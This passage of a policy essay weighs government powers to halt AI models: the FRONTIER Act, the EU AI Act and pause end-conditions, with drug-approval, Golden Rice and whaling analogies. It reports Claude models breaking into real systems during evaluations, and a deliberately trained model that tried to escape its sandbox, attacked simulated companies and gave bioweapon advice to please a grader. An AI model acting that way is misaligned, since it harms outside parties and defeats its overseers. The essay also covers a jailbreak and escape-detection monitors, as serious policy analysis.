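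Critics object that a company should not write the rule for stopping its own products. Futurism, the site that published Wilkins' article, ran a headline accusing Anthropic of lobbying secretly for a law that would let the government shut down a model only if it was poised to kill more than 50 people. Anthropic publicly supports a statutory power to block unsafe models. California also used the figure of 50, with the same $1 billion alternative, in its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors from both parties adopted it. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the later texts are not wholly independent support for the threshold.

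How likely the deaths must be before officials can act probably matters more than the number of deaths. A law that let officials act on a one in 1,000 chance of 50 deaths would be strict, while one that required such deaths to be nearly certain would hardly ever apply. A more serious problem is that the harm must come from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate suicides, or helped with thousands of small frauds, would never meet that requirement, however large the total. Supporters can reply that other laws deal with those harms and that an emergency power should be narrow. This is a reasonable defence of the threshold for a stop order, but it doesn't justify a framework that has no other way to restrict a model.

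Article 93 of the EU's AI Act sets much vaguer limits on the European Commission's power. The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the Union. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act therefore sets a lower bar for these measures, the harshest available, than for risk reduction. EU courts would probably narrow the power by requiring any measure to be proportionate.

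The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. Before restricting a model, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company, and it can make the company's promises binding instead of imposing a restriction. An order restricting a model has no expiry date, and a company that ignores it faces a fine rather than prison. The article covers models on the European market, so it gives the Commission little control over what a developer trains and uses privately in California.

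### How a pause ends

If a pause ends only when a condition is met, the person or body that decides whether it has been met can prolong the pause by refusing to say so. A fixed end date avoids this problem, as with New York's halt on large data centers, which ends within a year regardless of what is learned, unless the state acts again. Tying the end to a defined task leaves a little more room for dispute. In Texas, officials finished gathering information but had not lifted the grid pause by late November.

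The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when a regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. Outsiders could check this condition fairly easily, but it depends on the state of a government department rather than the danger of AI. A president could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving the department without staff, or end it within weeks by publishing thin rules. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with a similar condition, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails were in place.

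The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Under such a pledge, the developer judges both when the danger has arrived and when it has passed, with good access to information but very bad incentives.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets the most demanding conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". It does not name anyone to certify that either condition has been met.

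An international panel, perhaps modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, could certify the science. The choice of experts would matter, because many machine-learning engineers work for employers who want to proceed, and many safety researchers chose the field because they were worried. The required majority would matter as much. If the pause ended only when 90 percent of the panel agreed that development was safe, and 15 percent would object whatever the evidence, that 15 percent would hold a veto and the pause would be permanent. Under a simple majority, the same members would delay its end only slightly.

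The ban on commercial whaling shows how a pause with a scientific condition for ending it can continue even after the scientists have done their work. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised a comprehensive assessment by 1990. Its Scientific Committee developed a method for setting safe catches. When the commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the committee's chairman resigned. The commission accepted it the next year, but members never agreed on inspection rules, and lifting the ban takes a three-quarters majority. The ban remains in force, and many people are glad of that, but their reasons concern the ethics of killing whales at least as much as whale numbers. The purpose of a pause on superintelligence could easily change in the same way.

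Scientists would also find it harder to agree about superintelligence than about whale numbers, because nobody could examine the system before it was built. They might agree that a method of control works on existing models but disagree about whether it would work on a much more capable one. A law could require something more specific than consensus, such as a published set of tests that independent groups have repeated. That would not prove safety, but people reading the results could at least agree on whether the condition was met.

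Public support is mainly a question of values, so a lay body has the better claim to certify it. An opinion poll is quick, but its result depends on the wording. The United States has no national referendum, so the decision would fall to Congress, where those who can block legislation can keep the statute's default in place. A pause without an expiry date could therefore outlast public support by years, while a Senate minority could end a pause that needs renewal by blocking the renewal, even if most people still wanted it.

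A pause in one country would not stop developers elsewhere. The Sanders–Casar bill would therefore commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted such an agreement in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training runs, restrict some research and track AI chips to catch cheating. Two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve a formal treaty before the United States could ratify it.

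Each major power could also end such a pause by leaving it, so the pause would last only as long as the least worried of them supported it. This is another instance of the unilateralist's curse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 under an informal understanding, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Inspections would give the other members earlier warning of a departure but could not prevent it.

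### The June 2026 order under these proposals

Lutnick's order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came six weeks before the FRONTIER Act existed. The table compares what is publicly known about the order with the bill's main requirements.

| FRONTIER Act requirement | What happened in June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence; officials published no estimate of harm | Unknown |
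| Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or written reasons for skipping them | Hours of calls, and a 90-minute deadline by one account; evidence only verbal | Doubtful |
| Reasonably specific description of the danger | The letter concerned foreign spies; the conversations concerned a jailbreak | Probably failed |
| Stated conditions for lifting the order | The controls applied "until further notice" | Failed |
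| Copy to Congress within three days | No public account | Unknown |
| End within 45 days unless a final order follows | Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days | Met |

Most of the failures concern paperwork that a competent department could have produced in a day. The bill would not have required Lutnick to prove anything before he acted. It would also have let him stop Fable 5 openly, or order it offline only until a particular safeguard was in place, without relying on the rule about foreigners that cut off everyone's access.

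The bill's stronger protections would have taken effect only after the real order ended on 30 June. Anthropic could have requested a hearing immediately, but Lutnick would have had 30 days to decide, until about 12 July. He would not have needed a written finding or a technical assessment before 27 July, when the provisional order would have expired. During the 18 days that the real order lasted, Anthropic could have gone to court only on constitutional grounds. Its most useful right would have been to apply for the order's removal, which Lutnick would have had to answer within 14 days. He would also have had to publish his reasons for restoring Mythos 5 to selected users on 26 June and for lifting the remaining controls four days later.

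The bill would also have weakened Anthropic's main technical argument, which was that less capable models could find the same software flaws. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a *foundation model*, a term that covers the general-purpose models Anthropic tested. Anthropic could still argue that help from a widely available model is "publicly available" assistance, which the definition also excludes for weapons. A court would have to reconcile the two phrases.

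Whether the exclusivity clause would have invalidated the export-control letter depends on Lutnick's actual reasons. If he acted substantially because the jailbreak could lead to a catastrophic cyberattack, he would have had to use the FRONTIER Act's procedure. If his main concern was that people linked to the Chinese Communist Party had used Mythos, he could have argued that the clause didn't apply. His reasons remain unclear. A future secretary could avoid the procedure by wording a similar letter carefully.

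The AI Kill Switch Act might not have helped him, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, and the bill does not count events in structured testing as incidents. Lieu's office does cite the June restrictions as part of the background to the bill, though.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge that Friday afternoon. Its evidence was a report from Amazon, which was neither the developer nor an independent evaluator, and perhaps some tests of its own. Under the version that bars the agency from relying on its own assessment, it would first have needed an evaluator to confirm a significant risk or a breach of a listed duty. Fable 5 would almost certainly have stayed online over the weekend, as Anthropic wanted at the time. Customers would have kept a useful product if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic claims,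 but attackers would have had several more days to exploit it if it opened up Mythos's full hacking ability. Choosing between the designs based on this case requires the government's estimate of that second possibility and the date CAISI began its tests.

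## What vetoes do to safety work and beneficial uses

Each of these designs can stop dangerous work, but it can also stop useful work, including research that makes AI safer. The harm from blocking useful work is hard to measure, and officials have little reason to measure it.

### Errors that nobody sees

When a regulator blocks a drug that would have worked, patients die of their disease, and their families usually never learn that a treatment could have saved them. People injured by a drug it approved are easier to identify, and their doctors and lawyers can take up their cases. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, said he could not find one congressional investigation into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

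This changes what a self-interested official will do. The blocking threshold described earlier is B / (B + L), where B is the benefit of a safe project and L the loss from a harmful one. Suppose an official takes the full blame for false approvals but only a fraction v of the blame she deserves for false blocks. Her own threshold is then

vB / (vB + L)

If the loss from a harmful project is 19 times the benefit of a harmless one, a veto holder should block projects with more than a 5 percent chance of harm. But if she is blamed for all of the harm she allows and only a tenth of the benefit she blocks, she will block anything above about 0.5 percent. She will then refuse a project with a 2 percent chance of harm, although its expected value is 0.98 − 0.38 = 0.60 times the benefit. She would do this even with a perfect estimate of the risk, so better technical advice would not help.

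False blocks become visible when the people they harm know about them and organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency did speed up access. Customers of Claude Fable 5 likewise knew within hours what they had lost. But nobody in Illinois can know whether a therapy chatbot that never reached the market would have helped them. False blocks are therefore harder to see under prior approval than under a stop order. Visibility can also bias decisions towards approval, because a large developer can publicise its losses from a block, while thousands of small frauds committed with its model may never be traced to it.

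### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Golden Rice has two added genes that make the grain produce it too. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight, according to *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014). The rice passed safety assessments in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States in 2018. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting, according to PhilRice, the government institute that leads its development there.

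In October 2022, Greenpeace, the farmers' network Masipag and others asked a court for a *writ of kalikasan*, a Philippine remedy for environmental damage that threatens people in at least two cities or provinces. On 17 April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant. Justice Jennifer Joy Ong gave three reasons in the opinion (Ong, 2024, *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038*): scientists disagreed about the risks, so there might be grave threats to people and the environment; the government had issued the permits without adequate monitoring; and the crops would spread across the country, with no concrete way to track them.

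The court also held that without "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, good or bad, the precautionary principle called for action to avoid serious and irreversible damage, as Pulta (2024) reports in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. No crop could meet that standard. Disagreement among scientists is evidence of danger only if they disagree more often about harmful crops than about safe ones. None of the court's three reasons for the writ concerns the children who go without vitamin A. The argument about monitoring is much better, because a judge who knows no biology can tell whether anyone is monitoring a crop, and officials can fix the problem if no one is.

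*Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024), an opinion piece from the Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours biotechnology, contrasts the ruling with the 1992 Rio Declaration. The declaration says governments should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage, but it does not tell them to forbid whatever is uncertain. Philippine judges, however, also have their own procedural rules for environmental cases, which give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt, so they may have applied their law correctly, in which case the fault lies in the law.

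The order stopped field tests as well as planting, and field tests are one way to reduce the uncertainty that led to the order. The Philippine Supreme Court had already banned field trials of the eggplant in December 2015 and suspended all new applications for genetically modified crops. Seven months later it reversed itself because the trials were already over, and warned that a ruling on the merits would "unnecessarily arrest" further research.

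The Court of Appeals also retreated in 2024. In April it suspended applications for every genetically modified crop, but on 15 August it limited the ban to the two crops in the case. Golden Rice's opponents had asked for the change because Philippine farmers feed their animals imported modified maize and soya, according to the Inquirer's *CA: Only Bt eggplant, Golden Rice covered by ruling banning GMOs*. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that a second modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, won approval for planting in April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that Masipag wants officials to suspend that rice too.

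In late 2024, PhilRice asked the Philippine Supreme Court to lift the ban on Golden Rice (Arcalas, 2024, *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*), and the appeal seems to be still pending. ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, and the industry group CropLife have been running workshops for the country's judges. The judges may well learn useful biology there, but the organizers have an interest in how they rule.

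### 1.4 million life-years

Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the losses from an earlier and longer delay in India. Their model describes a government that knows the health benefits of Golden Rice but is unsure about a further "perceived cost", which can include political trouble. Waiting has an option value because information that would settle the question arrives at an unpredictable time. They calculated that a delay of about a decade made sense only if the government acted as if the perceived cost were at least $199 million a year. They estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over that decade.

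The $199 million measures how strongly something deterred the government and is not evidence that growing the rice would have cost anyone that much.

The main objection is that the calculation starts in 2002, when no farmer could have planted Golden Rice even if every government had approved it. The International Rice Research Institute reported in 2014 that its trial varieties yielded less than local ones, which was a problem for breeders, not regulators, to solve. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected the 2002 date. They add that regulation also slowed the breeding. Because regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, developers had to pick one and cross it into local varieties, when testing many in parallel would have been faster.

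That reply has some force, but it does not make the number reliable, because nobody has measured how much time looser rules would have saved breeders. Opposition did India no harm in that decade if breeders could not have produced a good variety before 2012 under any rules, but a great deal if looser rules would have saved them five years.

Critics also argue that vitamin supplements, fortified food and better diets make the rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that deficiency has fallen in places such as the Philippines, but point out that it persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where the alternatives have been available for years. This makes India a better choice than the Philippines for their estimate. The estimate does not apply to the 2024 ruling, because that ruling concerned the Philippines, where the problem is smaller.

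### A heart-attack trial

ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for heart attacks, is a clearer case because the treatments existed and worked. Between 1985 and 1987, doctors gave 17,187 patients streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots), aspirin, both or neither. Within five weeks, 13.2 percent of the patients who received neither had died of vascular causes, compared with 8.0 percent of those who received both. American ethics boards insisted on detailed written consent from people having heart attacks, and recruitment in the United States was slow. In *A Method to Estimate the Cost in Lives of Ethics Board Review of Biomedical Research*, Whitney and Schneider (2011) estimate that the resulting delay lasted about six months and led to several thousand deaths.

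The two treatments together saved 5.2 of every 100 patients, so the lost half-year led to 5,200 deaths for every 100,000 people who would have received both in that time.

The estimate assumes that the consent rules caused the whole delay, that ordinary patients would have benefited as much as those in the trial, and that doctors would have changed their practice six months sooner. The last assumption is safer than it looks because, although doctors adopt new treatments slowly, starting the whole process six months earlier still adds about six months' worth of treated patients at the eventual level of use.

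The choice of trial is a bigger problem. ISIS-2 found treatments that worked very well, so delaying it was bound to do a lot of harm. A judgment of ethics boards as a whole would also have to include trials of useless treatments, where delay did little harm, and dangerous trials that boards stopped or improved. The calculation also gives no value to consent. Still, Green and colleagues waited much longer at some sites than at others for approval of the same study, so much of that time can't have protected anyone.

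### How strict should drug approval be?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, studied the approval rule instead of a single decision. By convention, a drug passes a trial if a useless drug would have had less than a 2.5 percent chance of doing so well. Lowering that limit reduces false approvals and increases false blocks, unless the trial also gets bigger. The paper chooses the limit and the size of the trial together so as to minimise an expected cost, which in simplified form is

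P(useless) × P(approve | useless) × harm + P(effective) × P(reject | effective) × loss

The harm is the side effects patients suffer from a drug that doesn't help them. The loss depends on how much death and disability the disease causes, which the paper takes from American health statistics. The conventional limit turned out to be too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

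These limits describe how often a useless drug passes, which differs from how often an approved drug is useless, so they are not blocking thresholds. If half of all drugs tested work and a trial detects 90 percent of those, about 24 percent of drugs approved under a limit of 27.8 percent would be useless, compared with less than 3 percent under the conventional limit. A looser rule would probably also attract weaker drugs. If only one candidate in ten worked, nearly three quarters of the approved drugs would be useless, and dying patients would be buying them.

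A regulator could use the same method for AI, with a looser standard for a tool that spots tumours than for one that picks songs. But it would need to know how often systems of each kind are harmful and how often its tests miss the harmful ones. Drug regulators have decades of trials to draw on, but nobody has comparable data for frontier models.

### Thalidomide

Vetoes also save people. In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA had 60 days to object, after which the drug could go on sale. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier, thought the evidence of safety was weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She asked Merrell about reports of nerve damage in British patients, and then about the drug's effects in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors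 in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew the application the following March. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, including about 17 known cases in the United States.

Kelsey was a physician with a doctorate in pharmacology, and years earlier she had studied how a malaria drug affects rabbit fetuses. A lay official could have restarted the review clock just as easily but might not have seen any reason to. The case therefore supports vetoes in general much more than vetoes by lay officials. It also shows that a good decision to block a drug can be hard to recognize at the time. Kelsey had no proof of birth defects until November 1961, and Merrell complained about the delay.

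Congress changed the default in 1962 so that a new drug needed the agency's explicit approval. The judges in the Golden Rice case worried about a similar deadline, the 45 working days that Philippine rules allow for assessing a modified crop. A regulator told them that in practice her office pauses the count when assessors need more information, much as Kelsey did.

### When a halt stops the tests

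Evaluators often have to run an AI model with its safeguards off to find out what it can do. An order that forbids all use of the model also stops this testing. The clearest example so far is a halt that a company imposed on itself.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models. Anthropic's external evaluations had resumed by 31 August.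 Reuters reported that they had stopped for "several weeks", though Anthropic's post uses that phrase only for the training environments.

During the halt, outsiders could not run these tests on Anthropic's unreleased models, and the company seems to have restarted its own tests first. The halt therefore disrupted independent measurement most, which is the best-supported condition for a reliable veto. Nobody has reported a danger that went unnoticed as a result.

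The tests were better after the pause. Anthropic built a classifier that ends a run and alerts a human when a model tries to escape, and it asked outside evaluators to check before every run that the environment is sealed. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, so it added tests that imitate the conditions of the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. These are the company's own claims, and at the end of August it was still planning an independent review.

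Anthropic could make these repairs because it had stopped only some activities. It kept using unreleased models to attack its own test environments and find weak points. A government order against all internal use would have stopped that work too, and the developer might then have been unable to produce the evidence it needed to get the order lifted. The June order, for example, ended only after Anthropic trained a new classifier. In the meantime, the order interrupted defensive work with Mythos 5.

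Some safety research would alarm any inspector. To learn how bad habits develop, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. The resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies and gave advice on biological weapons to please a grader. Another AI model simulated the results of all its actions, so it had no real systems to attack. If read literally, a law against training models that behave this way would forbid this experiment, which is one of the better ones on how to prevent such behavior.

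### Exemptions and how to abuse them

A halt could allow safety work to continue by exempting particular activities. The table lists four that seem worth protecting, with the most likely abuse of each exemption and a limit that might prevent it. Nobody has tried these limits in an AI halt.

| Exempt activity | Likely abuse | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) | Calling a public launch a test | A cap on testers; no paying users; a sealed environment |
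| Repairing safeguards | Improving the model's abilities under the same label | A cap on computation; tests of ability before and after |
| Defensive security | Selling access to anyone who claims to be a defender | Named organisations; logs that officials can inspect |
| Research on misbehaving models | Building a dangerous model and keeping it | Simulated tools; a date for deleting the weights |

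Merrell's distribution of thalidomide is an example of the first kind of abuse. While Kelsey held up its application, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors under a law that let firms distribute unapproved drugs for research. Many of the doctors did not keep proper records. Although the veto kept thalidomide off the market, most of the known American victims were harmed by tablets distributed under this exemption.

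In whaling, a lay body caught a country abusing an exemption for research. The ban on commercial whaling still allows countries to kill whales for science, and Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales under one research programme and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". The judges compared the programme's design with its stated aims, which did not require them to settle any question of whale biology. They found that Japan could not justify the number of whales and had produced only two peer-reviewed papers from them.

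The same comparison would work for AI. A judge can ask why a safety test needs 2 million users, or why repairing a filter took a tenth of the computation of a full training run. Cases are harder when the safety work and the dangerous work are the same activity. A model that learns to find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. No definition of research will separate the two uses, so the practical question is who gets access.

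### How developers respond

A developer that expects a veto may change its behavior long before anyone uses one. It could invest more in safety, hide evidence, release early or move elsewhere. There is evidence of all four responses in other fields, but for AI there are only a few episodes and a lot of speculation.

A veto might lead developers to make safer models to avoid being blocked. Anthropic promised to help the government with testing after the June order, which suggests that the order had some influence, although the company had already worked with government testers for almost two years. A veto gives developers this incentive only if safer models are more likely to pass. If officials block companies they dislike, developers have more reason to spend money on lobbyists than on safety.

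There are well-documented cases of drug companies hiding evidence from regulators. Merrell also sold a cholesterol drug, MER/29, after giving the FDA falsified results from animal tests, and withdrew it in 1962 after patients developed cataracts. There is no proven case of an AI developer concealing a dangerous result to avoid a veto, but concealment would be easy. Claude models broke into three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them when it disclosed the incidents, and it said neither had noticed anything. The public knows about the break-ins because Anthropic looked for them and reported them. If that report had automatically led to a shutdown, other companies might decide not to look for similar incidents.

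American aviation deals with this by letting pilots report their own unintentional violations to NASA, in return for protection from most penalties. An AI law could treat prompt disclosure as a reason for a milder order. It could also require the tests, so that a developer can't stay ignorant on purpose.

The best evidence that people act early to avoid a coming restriction comes from forestry. Under American law, landowners can lose the right to log if an endangered woodpecker moves in. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, found that owners in North Carolina whose land was nearer to woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, so the law led to the loss of some of the habitat it was meant to protect. An AI developer that expects a licensing law next year has a similar reason to release its model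 this year, and if it publishes the weights, the law will come too late to stop the release. No developer has admitted to doing this, so it remains a conjecture for AI, but the possibility is a good argument for applying rules soon after announcing them.

Blocked work sometimes moves abroad. The FDA had not approved mitochondrial donation, so the New York doctor John Zhang had a couple's embryo implanted in Mexico, and the baby was born in 2016. A frontier AI developer would find it hard to leave the United States quickly, because it needs tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and several hundred specialists, while a fertility treatment needs only a clinic. Progress could still shift abroad without anyone moving, if foreign developers carried on.

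### What a national halt gains

How much that matters depends on how far behind the others are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, less than a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. Both figures may be out of date, and both summarise general ability, which may be a poor guide to danger. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests on the flaws in the Amazon report, but no earlier model had equalled Mythos on the British hacking tests.

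Suppose the United States stops improving its models, while foreign developers are g months behind and continue at a fraction r of the old pace. They will reach the halted level after

g / r months

If foreign developers are three months behind and keep their pace during an American halt, they catch up in three months. A year-long halt would then end with foreign models nine months ahead of where the Americans stopped. If foreign developers are a year behind and slow to half the pace, catching up takes two years, so the same halt looks much more useful.

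The followers' pace matters as much as their lag, and much less is known about it. Followers might slow down considerably, because they copy the leaders' methods, train on the output of closed models, and have fewer advanced chips. They might also speed up if investors and researchers moved to places where the work was still legal. No country has halted frontier development, so any value of r is a guess.

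Halting a model with a dangerous hacking ability is valuable even if open-weight models will match that ability in six months, provided defenders use the time to find and repair the flaws those models would exploit. The halted model may be the best tool for this work, so the value of the halt could depend on whether it includes an exemption for defensive security. Without one, the flaws would still be there when the open-weight models caught up.
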